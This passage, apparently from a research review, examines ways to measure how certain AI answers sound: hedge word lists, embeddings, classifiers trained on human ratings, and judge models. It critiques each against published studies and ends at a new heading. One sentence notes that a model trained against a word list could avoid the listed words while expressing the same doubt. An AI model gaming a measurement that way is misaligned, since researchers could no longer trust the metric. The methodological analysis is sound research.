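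van Nuenen and Sachdeva count "may" and "could" as hedges and ignore capital letters, so the month of May would count as a hedge. They leave out "would" and "should" because these usually express obligation or describe hypothetical situations. Parfenova and colleagues include "must" among their certainty expressions. Even when "must" does concern certainty, it can be weaker than a plain statement. Someone who says "It must be the battery" has probably worked it out by elimination, while someone who says "It's the battery" may have tested it.

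These other uses are more common in some tasks than in others. Repair instructions will use "must" and "could" to direct the user much more often than an answer about history will. If a study compares the two, the list may partly measure which answers give instructions. Researchers can check for this by reading a random sample of matches for each word, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva did for "reasonable".

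### Strength and phrases

A simple count also treats all hedges as equally strong. Oba and Berger's results for "I guess" and "I believe" contradict this. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses an earlier meta-analysis that averaged the meanings people gave to 35 common expressions. The average meanings are spread fairly evenly from "impossible" to "definite". A list that scores "possibly" and "probably" as one hedge each ignores the difference in their meanings.

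Weighted lists account for differences in how much confidence expressions convey. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* describes a list that gives each expression a perceived-confidence score from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 generated the expressions, and three smaller models scored sentences containing them, with human ratings as a guide. The method also records how widely the scores for each expression vary. But weights don't show whether "may" expresses a possibility or names a month.

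Short lists are especially likely to miss phrases. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" contains none of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's hedges, so it scores zero. Yet Fein and colleagues found that this phrase made reward models less likely to favour right answers. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the list would catch this phrase but not the many other ways people and models can express the same doubt.

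### Politeness, subject and language

Word lists also can't separate polite hedges from those that express doubt. The project managers Khan and colleagues studied were leading meetings, where "maybe we could look at the buttons" is often a tactful instruction, so their higher rate of hedging doesn't show that they were less sure than Llama. The researchers' rules for selecting remarks may also have helped raise that rate, because they favoured questions, modal verbs and phrases such as "how might", which often contain hedges.

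The normal amount of hedging also varies between subjects. Shao and Sourati used one of the trained classifiers and found that papers in physics, mathematics and computer science stated their conclusions with more certainty on average than papers in biology, psychology or sociology. A score that is ordinary in one subject may therefore be unusually cautious in another. A researcher who pools answers from several subjects should compare each answer with others on the same subject.

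Translating a list won't make its scores comparable across languages, because a hedge can signal less doubt in one language than in another, as Rathi and colleagues found with Japanese and English. Other languages can also express doubt through grammar. French newspapers, for example, often put unconfirmed reports in the conditional, which a translated list of English adverbs would miss.

### Combining sentences

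Longer answers usually contain several claims, which may differ in certainty. Researchers can score the whole text at once, as Parfenova and colleagues did, or score each sentence and combine the results. Shao and Sourati compared taking the mean with taking the minimum, the score of the least certain sentence. They preferred the minimum because a paper's conclusions usually contain a few uncertain sentences among many neutral ones, and those few barely change the mean. If one sentence in a ten-sentence answer scores −1 and the rest score 0, the mean is −0.1 and the minimum is −1.

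The minimum makes sense for checking whether authors doubt any part of their conclusions, but it works less well for predicting whether someone will accept a particular claim. For example, the answer "The bridge opened in 1932. Tickets may cost more at weekends." has a minimum of −1 because of the sentence about ticket prices, although it states the opening date plainly.

The minimum also tends to fall as answers get longer. If each sentence independently has a 10% chance of containing a hedge, a 5-sentence answer has a 41% chance of containing at least one, and a 20-sentence answer has an 88% chance. Long answers would seem less certain even if the model hedged at the same rate per sentence.

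Studies of compliance would usually do better to score the sentence that states the claim or recommendation, plus any nearby sentence that qualifies it. In "The bridge opened in 1932. I haven't checked this," the second sentence qualifies the first, so a study would need to score both, although neither contains a word from van Nuenen and Sachdeva's list.

### Where word lists are still useful

Word lists work well when researchers know exactly which words to look for. In an experiment that adds "might" or "definitely" to otherwise identical answers, a program can confirm that every answer received the right word. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used counts in a similar way to check their rewritten papers. These checks can confirm that the wording changed but don't measure how much the change affected readers.

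Lists can also detect small average differences across many similar texts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that telling a dispute in the third person raised the certainty of the models' explanations by 0.082 per 100 words. The explanations averaged roughly 90 words, so this is a change of about one hedge or booster in every 13 explanations. We can't infer anything about a single explanation from a difference this small, and readers might never notice it.

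Word lists take little computing power to apply and are easy to inspect. Anyone with the list and the matching rules can reproduce a score and see which words produced it, so mistakes such as counting the month of May as a hedge are easy to find. This openness also makes a list easy to game if developers use it as a training target, since a model can avoid the listed words and still express the same doubt or certainty in other ways.

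Before using a word list to study acceptance, researchers could ask several people to rate how certain a few hundred of the outputs sound, without showing them the list's scores. The correlation between the ratings and the scores would show how much the list is likely to understate the effect of certainty. Researchers could then use the outputs with the largest disagreements to decide which words to add, remove or treat differently, and test the revised list on a new set of rated outputs.

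## How well do embeddings and trained classifiers measure it?

Trained classifiers usually match readers' impressions of certainty better than word lists do, but they lose much of their accuracy on kinds of text they weren't trained on. General-purpose embeddings work less well, because they mainly reflect a text's topic and barely change when words such as "not" or "might" are added.

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The numbers depend on the whole text, so an embedding could in principle reflect a phrase that nobody put on a word list, such as "I'm not entirely sure".

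### Projecting a text on a certainty axis

The simplest way to get a certainty score from embeddings has three steps:

1. Collect some texts that sound certain and some that hedge, and average the embeddings in each group.
2. Subtract the hedged average from the certain one. The result, d, is an arrow that points from hedged texts toward certain ones.
3. Measure how far a new text's embedding, x, lies along that arrow:

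score = (x · d) / |d|

Here x · d means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results, and |d| is the length of the arrow.

The weakness of this method is that d contains every average difference between the two groups, not just the difference in certainty. Suppose an embedding has only two coordinates. The first is wording, from −1 (hedged) to 1 (certain), and the second is topic, from 0 (biology) to 2 (physics). The certain examples average (1, 1.5) and the hedged ones (−1, 0.5), because more of the certain examples are about physics. Then d is (2, 1), its length is √5, and four new texts get these scores:

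| New text | Coordinates | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, physics | (0, 2) | 2/√5 = 0.89 |
| Certain, biology | (1, 0) | 2/√5 = 0.89 |
| Hedged, physics | (−1, 2) | 0 |
| Neutral, biology | (0, 0) | 0 |

The neutral physics text scores as high as the certain biology text because the score reflects topic as well as certainty. This could easily happen with real texts, since Shao and Sourati found that physics papers state their conclusions with more certainty than biology papers.

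Matched pairs reduce the leakage. If each claim has a certain and a hedged version, subtracting the hedged version from the certain one cancels out the topic. For a physics claim, (1, 2) − (−1, 2) = (2, 0), and a biology claim gives the same result. With d = (2, 0), the neutral physics text scores 0 and the certain biology text scores 1.

Subtraction only removes what stays the same within each pair. If every hedged version begins "I'm not sure, but", it will also be longer and in the first person, so the axis will partly measure length and pronouns. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025) faced a similar problem in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, when they used GPT-3.5 to write hedged and negated versions of 31,000 sentences. The model kept reusing the same few hedges, so they gave it a random one from a list of 179. They also discarded versions that differed too much from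 the original. One hedged rewrite, about job cuts at UBS, left out the bank's loss of 8.1 billion Swiss francs.

Topic may still affect the certainty score even when the pairs are well matched, because embeddings don't have separate coordinates for wording and topic. The direction that separates hedged from certain wording may also partly separate topics. Comparing only texts that make the same claim is safer, because the topic then adds about the same amount to every score.

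### Small words that embeddings miss

General-purpose embeddings can place a sentence close to its denial. Truong and colleagues compared "Global warming is real" with three other sentences, using both MPNet, a widely used embedding model, and a version of MPNet they had retrained. The scores are cosine similarities, where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction.

| Compared with "Global warming is real" | MPNet | Retrained MPNet |
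|---|---|---|
| "There is no doubt that global warming is real." | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| A statement that the evidence for global warming is insufficient | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| "Global warming is a hoax." | 0.81 | 0.39 |

The original MPNet scored the denial as more similar to the claim than the emphatic agreement was. Embedding models learn what words mean from the words around them, and people discuss a claim and its denial in similar words. In a test that required matching two contrasting queries to the right documents, the original MPNet got both right only 8% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing and 41% for the retrained version.

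The retraining can't be used as is to measure certainty, though, because a certainty measure needs to distinguish hedged sentences from unhedged ones. The retraining moved each sentence's embedding away from that of its negated version but toward that of its hedged version, so the model learned to treat "I will probably go to school" as meaning nearly the same as "I will go to school". Truong and colleagues also note that none of their benchmarks explicitly measured hedging.

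Standard benchmark rankings are little help in choosing an embedding for this purpose. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that these benchmarks consist largely of tasks such as document search and sorting texts by subject, so it is unclear how well the leading models handle negation.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues found high similarity between hedged and plain texts for their rewritten papers. A projection onto a certainty axis could still detect hedging if hedges move every text's embedding slightly in the same direction. But differences in topic are much larger, so they could hide this movement if they affect the projection even a little. There appears to be no published test of whether such a projection predicts how models or people respond to the text.

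### Learning from human ratings

Researchers can ask people to rate texts by how certain they sound, then fine-tune a language model (train it further) to predict those ratings, instead of averaging embeddings. The model is called a regressor if it outputs a number and a classifier if it outputs a category. With varied enough examples, it can learn to distinguish certainty from topic.

Pei and Jurgens trained such a regressor on the same six-point ratings of scientific findings that they had used to test hedge counts. At least two trained readers had rated each of the first 1,000 findings, but the later ones seem to have had only one reader each. Their best model was a fine-tuned version of SciBERT, a language model originally trained on scientific papers. These are the correlations between each method's predictions and the readers' ratings:

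| Method | Full test set | Random sample only |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for individual hedge words | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Weights for all words | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa, a general language model | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| SciBERT | 0.63 | 0.57 |

The random sample represents ordinary scientific writing better, because Pei and Jurgens chose many of the other findings because they contained hedges or because an earlier model's predictions for them were uncertain. A correlation of 0.57 means SciBERT's predictions accounted for about a third of the variation in the ratings.

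SciBERT's advantage over word lists is smaller than the top row suggests. The simple hedge count had a correlation of −0.55 across the whole dataset, not much weaker than SciBERT's 0.63 on the full test set. SciBERT's accuracy also varied between training runs. Pei and Jurgens used the best of five runs for their later analyses, but its correlation of 0.70 probably overstates how well the model would do on new findings.

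The comparison by Shao and Sourati provides independent support. This regressor was one of the two trained models that beat hedge counts, and both also beat GPT-4 and a general model not trained to rate certainty. They tested GPT-4 in September 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current models. Only 50 of the test sentences were labeled "certain", compared with 237 "uncertain" and 662 "neutral", so the test mainly measured whether a method could tell uncertain sentences from neutral ones.

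### From science to arguments and chatbots

Ghafouri and colleagues assembled 800 texts, 160 from each of five sources, to measure certainty in more kinds of writing. Fourteen people rated how assertive the texts were from 0 to 10. The correlation between one person's ratings and the group's average was typically about 0.7, but ranged from 0.50 to 0.81.

They fine-tuned several models on these ratings. When the test texts came from the same five sources, a fine-tuned GPT-4o had less than half the squared error of earlier methods. For a harder test, they trained each model on four of the sources and tested it on the fifth. The table gives the standardised squared error (lower is better) on each source. The first two rows are for models not trained on this dataset.

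| Model | Science findings | Persuasive arguments | News comments | Reddit debates | Explanations by Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and Jurgens's SciBERT | 0.83 | 1.91 | 1.92 | 2.31 | 1.56 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 1.42 | 1.07 | 1.16 | 0.75 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.42 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, fine-tuned | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The meaning of an error of 1 depends on the standardisation. If standardisation rescales only the human ratings, a model that always guessed the average rating would have an error of about 1. If it also gives the model's scores the same average and spread as the ratings, an error of 1 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 and an error of 2 to no correlation.

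On either interpretation, the SciBERT regressor was of little use outside science. Its error on science findings may also be artificially low, because those texts came from the dataset used to develop it. The fine-tuned GPT-4o did worst on explanations written by a language model, the source most like a chatbot's answers. The fine-tuned Llama model performed about equally well on all five sources, but Ghafouri and colleagues added it later and used GPT-4o for the rest of their study.

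They then compared the fine-tuned GPT-4o's scores with ratings from 467 people in the US. Each person read four explanations of why a political claim was true or false. Some were originals, and others were GPT-4o rewrites that were more or less assertive but about the same length.

| Explanations | Correlation between model scores and human ratings |
|---|---|
| All | 0.59 |
| Less assertive rewrites | 0.05 |
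| Originals | 0.40 |
| More assertive rewrites | 0.37 |

The overall correlation comes partly from the deliberate contrast between the three versions. Correlations within each version are naturally lower because the texts vary less, but the 0.40 among the original explanations is more realistic because those texts are more like what chatbot users see. Among the less assertive texts, the model's scores were essentially unrelated to people's ratings.

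Some individual scores look wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, a passage that speaks of "the undeniable truth" scored 0.42, while one that concludes that "it's difficult to assess the accuracy of the claim" scored 0.68. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a model can firmly assert that there isn't enough evidence. Such a text may sound assertive but leave the reader unsure about the claim.

The rating instructions made this confusion more likely by defining assertiveness as how "strongly and confidently" a text presents its arguments. An angry or forceful argument could get a high rating without sounding especially sure of its facts. The score may therefore not measure what its users think it measures, which is a problem of construct validity.

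### A mapper for hedged answers

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) built a tool specifically for answers from language models. They asked GPT-5 and three other models to word answers to 200 factual questions at five levels, from high confidence to complete uncertainty. Mechanical Turk workers gave 10,000 of these answers five ratings each, on a scale from 0 to 100.

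Tao and colleagues used the ratings to train a confidence mapper, a small language model that turns the wording of an answer into a score. The table compares its errors on new answers with those of other methods. The right-hand column shows the square root of the squared error, a typical error in points on the 100-point scale.

| Method | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Mapper trained on human ratings | 50.68 | 7 points |
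| Mapper trained on the requested confidence levels | 85.19 | 9 points |
| GPT-5, asked for a confidence score | 183.23 | 14 points |
| GPT-5, asked for a decisiveness score | 278.39 | 17 points |

The mapper is also much faster than GPT-5. It scored the answers to a set of questions in 1.3 seconds, while GPT-5 took more than ten minutes.

However, the way Tao and colleagues filtered the ratings makes the mapper look more accurate than it probably is. They used ratings from workers who had followed the instructions carefully to calculate an acceptable range for each confidence level, and discarded ratings outside it. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. They then tested the mapper only on the 1,622 answers that still had at least three ratings.

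Some of the discarded ratings were surely careless, but others may have come from readers who thought an answer sounded more or less certain than its intended level. With those ratings removed, the mapper can do well just by recognising which of the five levels an answer was written for. The human-rated training examples had gone through the same filter, which gave the mapper an advantage over GPT-5.

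About 61% of the test answers were at the moderate level and only 4% at the high level, so the average error is a poor guide to the error on very confident answers.

### Readers who disagree

Chatbot users may disagree about how certain a text sounds much more than the raters who label the classifiers' training data. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 129 crowd workers compared pairs of texts and judged which sounded more certain. Their agreement was about 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pei and Jurgens's readers reached 0.67, but only after an hour of training followed by practice rounds and discussion. Training the raters makes the data more consistent but may make it less representative of ordinary readers.

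Averaging the ratings hides disagreement among readers that could affect compliance. Suppose everyone rates one phrase as 50% certain, while half of readers rate another at 20% and half at 80%. A regressor trained on averages would score both phrases at 50%. If people act on an answer only when it sounds at least 60% certain to them, nobody would act on the first phrase and half would act on the second.

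Belem and colleagues also tested a classifier that sorts texts into three levels of certainty. Its correlation with the crowd's average judgement was about 0.31, slightly below the 0.34 for a typical individual worker and further below the 0.47 for a judge model, a general language model asked to make the same comparison.

### Too little room at the top

Trained models can also miss changes in certainty when a text already sounds sure. Belem and colleagues had two language models make minimal edits to 400 scientific findings so that they sounded more certain, less certain or equally certain. The trained models they tested, including Pei and Jurgens's, did not reliably detect the changes. These models gave nearly all the texts high scores, which left little room to separate moderately certain texts from very certain ones.

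This is a particular problem for studying boosters. If a regressor scores "It opened in 1932" at 5.6 out of 6, adding "definitely" can raise the score by at most 0.4. That small gap would be correct if readers also hear little difference between the two sentences. But a researcher who used such a score and found that boosters had no effect could not tell whether readers had ignored them or the regressor had failed to measure the difference.

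### Longer answers and other languages

A regressor trained on single sentences needs a rule for combining its scores when an answer is longer. In *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024) applied one of Pei and Jurgens's models to explanations by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They scored each assumption in an explanation, scored the explanation's summary, and added up the scores. The total depends on length as well as certainty. Five assumptions that score 4 each add 20 points, while three that score 6 each add only 18.

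Dalal and colleagues used this total to choose between two explanations, each supporting a different answer. They chose the right answer 56% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Length may explain some of that success, because choosing the explanation with fewer logical steps also gave the right answer 53% to 67% of the time.

Topic and fluency could also influence the scores. In Pei and Jurgens's test, a model that used every word did far better than one that used only hedge words. Some of the extra words that helped may have been certainty cues missing from the hedge list, but others may only have identified topics in which findings tend to be tentative. Fluent writing might also score higher than clumsy writing with the same hedges. Researchers can check for both effects by scoring sentences that share the same hedges but vary in topic or fluency.

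All three sets of human ratings are for English texts. A multilingual model might recognise a Japanese hedge but overestimate how much doubt it conveys to Japanese readers. Correcting this would require ratings from those readers, not just translated training data.

### No test against receivers' behaviour

None of these tools has been validated against what receivers do. Pei and Jurgens compared their regressor with readers' ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues write that they did not study effects on people's beliefs. Tao and colleagues also compared the mapper's scores with whether answers were right, and Dalal and colleagues did the same with their own scores. A score could match readers' ratings or correctness without predicting acceptance, since people may notice that an answer sounds unsure and still accept it because they have no better alternative.

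Existing experiments could provide the missing test. Kim and colleagues, for example, randomly added hedges to medical answers and recorded whether people gave the same answer as the AI. Researchers could score those answers with each tool and check whether people accepted higher-scoring answers to the same question more often.

Embeddings and classifiers trained on human ratings would need a separate test for receivers that are models, because models can react to hedges differently from people. When Lee and colleagues hedged right answers, GPT-4o rejected many that it would otherwise have accepted, while human graders' accuracy hardly changed. A tool could have predicted perfectly how certain those answers sounded to people and still predicted GPT-4o's verdicts poorly.

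## How well do judge models measure it?

The best judge models match people's average ratings of certainty about as closely as a typical individual rater does. But what their scores mean depends largely on the prompt, and a judge may score a claim higher because it is true rather than because it sounds certain.

A judge model is a general-purpose language model that researchers instruct to rate how certain a text sounds, giving a number such as 0.8. Researchers don't have to train it on human ratings, and it can take account of sentences that no word list would contain, such as "I haven't checked this".

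### Four versions of the question

In 2024, Yona and colleagues used Google's Gemini Ultra to judge decisiveness. It read a question and an answer, wrote out the claim in the answer, and rated from 0 to 1 how likely the claim was to be true, based on the answer alone. Earlier work had recorded only whether an answer contained a hedge, which puts "I'm almost sure" and "I have no idea" in the same group.

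Worked examples in the prompt set the scale. An answer that began with "I think" received 0.8. Another answer placed an event in either the first or second episode of a television season, and each episode received 0.5. That answer contains no hedging word, so a method based on a word list would have scored it as a plain statement.

Later researchers used the same method but asked the judge to rate different things. *MetaFaith* had its judge rate how assertive a statement was. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to rate how certain 80 models were of their own answers. The judges in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* rated how much confidence a sentence's tone and wording expressed.

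| Prompt | What the judge rates | What the judge reads | Score for declining to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yona and colleagues | How likely the claim is to be true, going by the answer | Question and answer | 1 |
| *MetaFaith* | How assertive the statement is | Statement only | 1 |
| Tao and colleagues | How certain the model is of its answer | Question and answer | 0 |
| *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* | How much confidence the tone and wording express | Sentence only | Near 1 if firm, otherwise near 0 |

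How sure a sentence sounds can differ from how probable it makes a claim. "It is highly unlikely that the bridge opened in 1940" sounds quite sure, but it gives a 1940 opening a low probability. The *MetaFaith* prompt is meant to measure assertiveness, but it also ranks "chances are slight" as more assertive than "highly unlikely". A firm denial therefore scores near the bottom of the scale, along with real doubt.

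The 2026 method also replaced the single judge with a panel. Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B each score a sentence three times. Their prompt includes example phrases with the average and spread of the scores that people gave them. The panel's nine scores are then summarised by their average, m, and a measure of agreement called the concentration, which depends on their variance, v:

concentration = m(1 − m) / v − 1

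If the scores average 0.7 and have a variance of 0.01, the concentration is 20. If the variance is 0.04, it falls to 4.25. The idea is that when judges disagree about a phrase, readers would also interpret it differently. However, nine scores from three models are not equivalent to scores from nine readers, and the published validation compares only the models' scores with people's, not how much each group disagrees.

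Averaging removes less error than it seems to if the judges make similar mistakes. If each judge's errors have the same variance and any two judges' errors correlate at ρ, the share of that variance left after averaging n judges is:

ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

With three judges, a third of the error variance remains if their errors are unrelated, but 73% remains if their errors correlate at 0.6.

### Agreement with human ratings

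In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan compared eight judges on the 800 texts that Ghafouri and colleagues collected, using the *MetaFaith* prompt. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation measures how similarly they rank the texts.

| Judge | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Squared error |
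|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.680 | 0.663 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.649 | 0.528 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o | 0.639 | 0.620 | 1.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.578 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.617 | 0.475 | 1.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.599 | 0.544 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 | 0.554 | 0.534 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.514 | 0.544 | 0.97 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash accounts for about 46% of the variation in the average human ratings. This is respectable, because a single person's ratings of these texts typically correlated with the group's average at about 0.7, which corresponds to about 49% of the variation. The 46% figure may be slightly too high, since Liu and Cohan tried each judge at three randomness settings and reported the best result.

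The ratings are also a problem. The judge and the human raters were given the same definition of assertiveness, so they may agree partly because both gave high scores to forceful writing.

The squared errors add little to the correlations. When researchers rescale two sets of scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the squared error depends only on the Pearson correlation, r:

squared error = 2 × (1 − r)

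This formula reproduces the reported errors for Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini. But it gives 0.72 for GPT-4o instead of the reported 1.78, and 0.77 for Gemini 3 Flash instead of 1.04. Either those two errors come from a different calculation or the table contains mistakes, so the correlations are safer to rely on.

Judges do much better when the test uses single phrases. Liu and Cohan took 110 sentences for each of 16 common phrases, had Gemini 2.0 Flash score them, and compared the average for each phrase with a survey of what people take the phrase to mean. Here are seven of the phrases:

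| Phrase | Median human reading | Judge's average score | In the judge's prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost no chance" | 0.02 | 0.03 | No |
| "Little chance" | 0.10 | 0.14 | Yes |
| "Probably not" | 0.25 | 0.33 | Yes |
| "About even" | 0.50 | 0.55 | Yes |
| "Better than even" | 0.60 | 0.64 | No |
| "We believe" | 0.75 | 0.75 | No |
| "Highly likely" | 0.90 | 0.90 | No |

For 13 of the 16 phrases, the judge's average fell within the middle half of people's answers. The prompt mentions 11 of the phrases and gives numerical scores for sentences containing five of those 11, which could have made the test too easy. But the judge came closer on the five phrases it doesn't mention, with an average gap of 0.01, compared with 0.03 for the other 11. The judge may still have learned the survey's results in training.

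An average over 110 sentences can also be accurate even when the individual scores are inaccurate. This is probably one reason the judge matched people so closely on phrases but reached only 0.68 on whole texts. Yona and colleagues had used the same survey to check Gemini Ultra, with hedges inserted into 100 answers, and they too compared averages.

Tao and colleagues tested Llama 4 Maverick as a judge on 7,800 sentences, such as "Laura believes it is doubtful that their boss owns a blue car", built from 30 names, 13 certainty phrases and 20 statements about everyday life. The model's scores rose with the strength of the phrase, from "highly unlikely" to "almost certain". They call the judge reliable on this basis, but they don't report a correlation with human ratings.

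The validation also used a different prompt from the main study. In the phrase test, the judge estimated how likely the statement was from the named person's point of view. In the main study, it read an exam question and a model's step-by-step answer, then rated the model's certainty. A judge could do well on the first task and badly on the second.

Neither phrase test included plain statements or boosters such as "definitely", so the tests can't show whether judge models can distinguish degrees of certainty at the top of the scale, where most chatbot answers fall.

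The three-judge panel has the highest published agreement with people, with Pearson and Spearman correlations of 0.85. However, it was tested on the heavily filtered human ratings behind the confidence mapper, and the example phrases in its prompt came from the same project. Both probably raised the correlations, so they don't show that three small judges are better than Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Changing the model or the prompt

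Replacing a judge with a newer model can make the measurement worse. Gemini 2.0 Flash's ratings correlated more strongly with human ratings than those of any of the four later Gemini models. Its Spearman correlation was 0.66, while Gemini 3 Flash's was 0.48. The margins of error are roughly 0.04 to 0.06, so this gap is too large to be due to chance, though the smaller gaps in the table could be. This may be because more capable models reason more about whether a text's argument is sound, or because they use the scale differently.

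Certainty scores from studies that used different judge models may not be comparable. Scores could also change within a study if the provider updates the judge partway through, even though the texts stay the same. Researchers can guard against this by sticking to one version of the judge and rescoring a set of human-rated texts whenever they change judges.

There is less evidence on prompts. Liu and Cohan report that other prompts did not substantially change their comparison of judges, but they give no figures. Yona and colleagues found that asking for a number worked better than using the probability of a positive answer to the question "Is this statement decisive?" In the test of the confidence mapper, GPT-5 made slightly larger errors when the prompt asked for decisiveness instead of confidence.

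For some answers, the choice of prompt matters far more than this. The example "I don't know which episode you're referring to" has a score of 1 in the prompt by Yona and colleagues and 0 in the version that Tao and colleagues adapted from it.

### What one prompt counts as certain

The instructions for the three-judge panel in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* show how such decisions define certainty before a judge reads a single answer. They use a scale from 0 to 100 and contain four main rules:

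- A sentence that declines to answer because there isn't enough information, in a firm tone, should score towards 100.
- A random guess or an abstention should score towards 0.
- A sentence with strong certainty or no hedging should score towards 100.
- A short, decisive answer should also score towards 100.

Applied to some possible answers about the opening of the Sydney Harbour Bridge, the rules give these results:

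| Answer | Score under the rules |
|---|---|
| "1932" | Near 100 |
| "It opened in 1932." | Near 100 |
| "It definitely opened in 1932." | Near 100 |
| "The passage does not give a date." | Near 100 |
| "At a random guess, 1932." | Near 0 |
| "I don't know when it opened." | Near 0, or near 100 |

The last answer fits two conflicting rules. It should score near 0 because it is an abstention, but near 100 because it contains no hedge. Its score depends on which rule the judge gives more weight, and this may vary between judges.

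The rules also put plain and boosted statements together at the top of the scale. Readers may well hear both as equally certain, but researchers studying boosters need to test that. Rathi and colleagues reported that people relied less on answers with strong boosters than on plain ones. Scores that follow these rules can't be used to detect such a difference, because both kinds of answer would get about 100.

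Because short answers score near 100, an answer's certainty score depends partly on its format. One prompt for the same paper's exam questions required models to return only the letter of their choice. A reply of "B" has no room for a hedge, so it scores near 100 whether the model was sure or guessing. A reader might also find a bare letter much less confident than a full sentence.

The human-rated example phrases bring the judge's scores closer to the raters' scores, but when a sentence contains one of these phrases, the judge can mostly copy that phrase's score. It then works much like a weighted word list and may overlook context that changes what the phrase means.

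These rules could matter a lot to a study of compliance if some outputs are refusals. In a hypothetical set of 100 outputs, receivers accept 48 of 60 plain answers and 12 of 20 hedged ones. The other 20 are firm refusals, such as "The records do not give a date", which contain no answer to accept.

| Treatment of refusals | Certain outputs accepted | Uncertain outputs accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
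| Scored as certain | 48 of 80 (60%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | None |
| Scored as uncertain | 48 of 60 (80%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 50 points |
| Left out | 48 of 60 (80%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 20 points |

The same outputs and receivers can therefore show no relationship, a modest one or a very strong one, depending on how refusals are treated. Leaving refusals out is best here because the question is whether people accept an answer. Yona and colleagues left them out, so the score of 1 that their prompt gives refusals did not affect their results. Models refused about 1% of their questions under an ordinary prompt and 10% when told to express uncertainty, so a researcher who copied the prompt but kept the refusals could get quite different results.

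### Claims the judge can check

A judge model has usually learned something about the subject of the text it scores. If it gives "The capital of France is Paris" a higher certainty score than "The capital of France is London", its scores depend on truth as well as wording.

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*. They compared the numbers that people and models assigned to phrases such as "probably" when another speaker used them about true and false statements. The speaker's certainty was the same in both cases, so the truth of the statement should have made no difference. But it affected the models' numbers more than it affected people's.

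Even a small bias of this kind could create a false link between certainty and compliance. Suppose a model words all its answers with equal certainty, but a judge scores the right ones at 0.95 and the wrong ones at 0.80. Receivers, who know a little about the subject, accept 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The answers with higher certainty scores would then be accepted 50 percentage points more often.

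The phrase tests can easily miss this bias. If half the sentences containing "probably" are true and half are false, a judge that scores the true ones 0.08 too high and the false ones 0.08 too low will still get the right average. Tao and colleagues avoided the problem in their phrase test by using statements that the judge couldn't check, such as whether someone's boss owns a blue car. That isolates the meaning of the phrase, but it doesn't show how the judge scores answers it can check.

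The results of their main study don't rule out such an effect. The table shows how often a randomly chosen right answer got a higher certainty score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. It compares the judge's scores for each model's wording with two signals from the model itself.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Judge's score | Stated confidence | Token probabilities |
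|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.8% | 0.763 | 0.526 | 0.570 |
| Mistral-7B | 26.3% | 0.760 | 0.495 | 0.486 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.7% | 0.705 | 0.689 | 0.688 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.684 |

Mistral-7B's stated confidence and token probabilities were no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones, but the judge's scores separated them well. It would be surprising if the doubt Mistral expressed in words were that informative when the other two signals were not.

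Tao and colleagues found that the smallest models often failed to follow the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty, and that the judge tended to score such answers as very uncertain. Many of the answers were also wrong, so the judge was partly detecting careless output rather than uncertain wording.

The judge's own knowledge could also explain some of the pattern. Llama 4 Maverick answered 78.7% of the same questions correctly, and it saw each question along with the other model's reasoning, so it could have recognised many of a weak model's mistakes and lowered its score for them. Tao and colleagues did not test this, and their data can't separate the effect of the judge's knowledge from the effect of careless output.

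Hiding the question from the judge removes one source of this bias, but the judge can still recognise that a sentence such as "The capital of France is London" is false. The prompt for the three-judge panel also includes an instruction not to use outside knowledge. That may help, although Lee and colleagues found that grader models still penalised hedges after a similar warning. Averaging the three judges' ratings won't remove the bias if all three know that the capital is Paris.

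A direct test would put true and false claims into identical sentences:

knowledge effect = average score for true versions − average score for false versions

A judge that responds only to wording would give the true and false versions of a claim the same score, whether the claim used "might be", "is" or "is definitely". EoBench already contains thousands of false claims in all three forms, so researchers would only need to add the true versions. They could also replace the key fact in each answer with a neutral placeholder, such as "It might have opened in [year]", and check how much the scores change. This wouldn't work for every answer, because the reasons a model gives can also reveal whether the claim is true.

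### When the judge resembles the receiver

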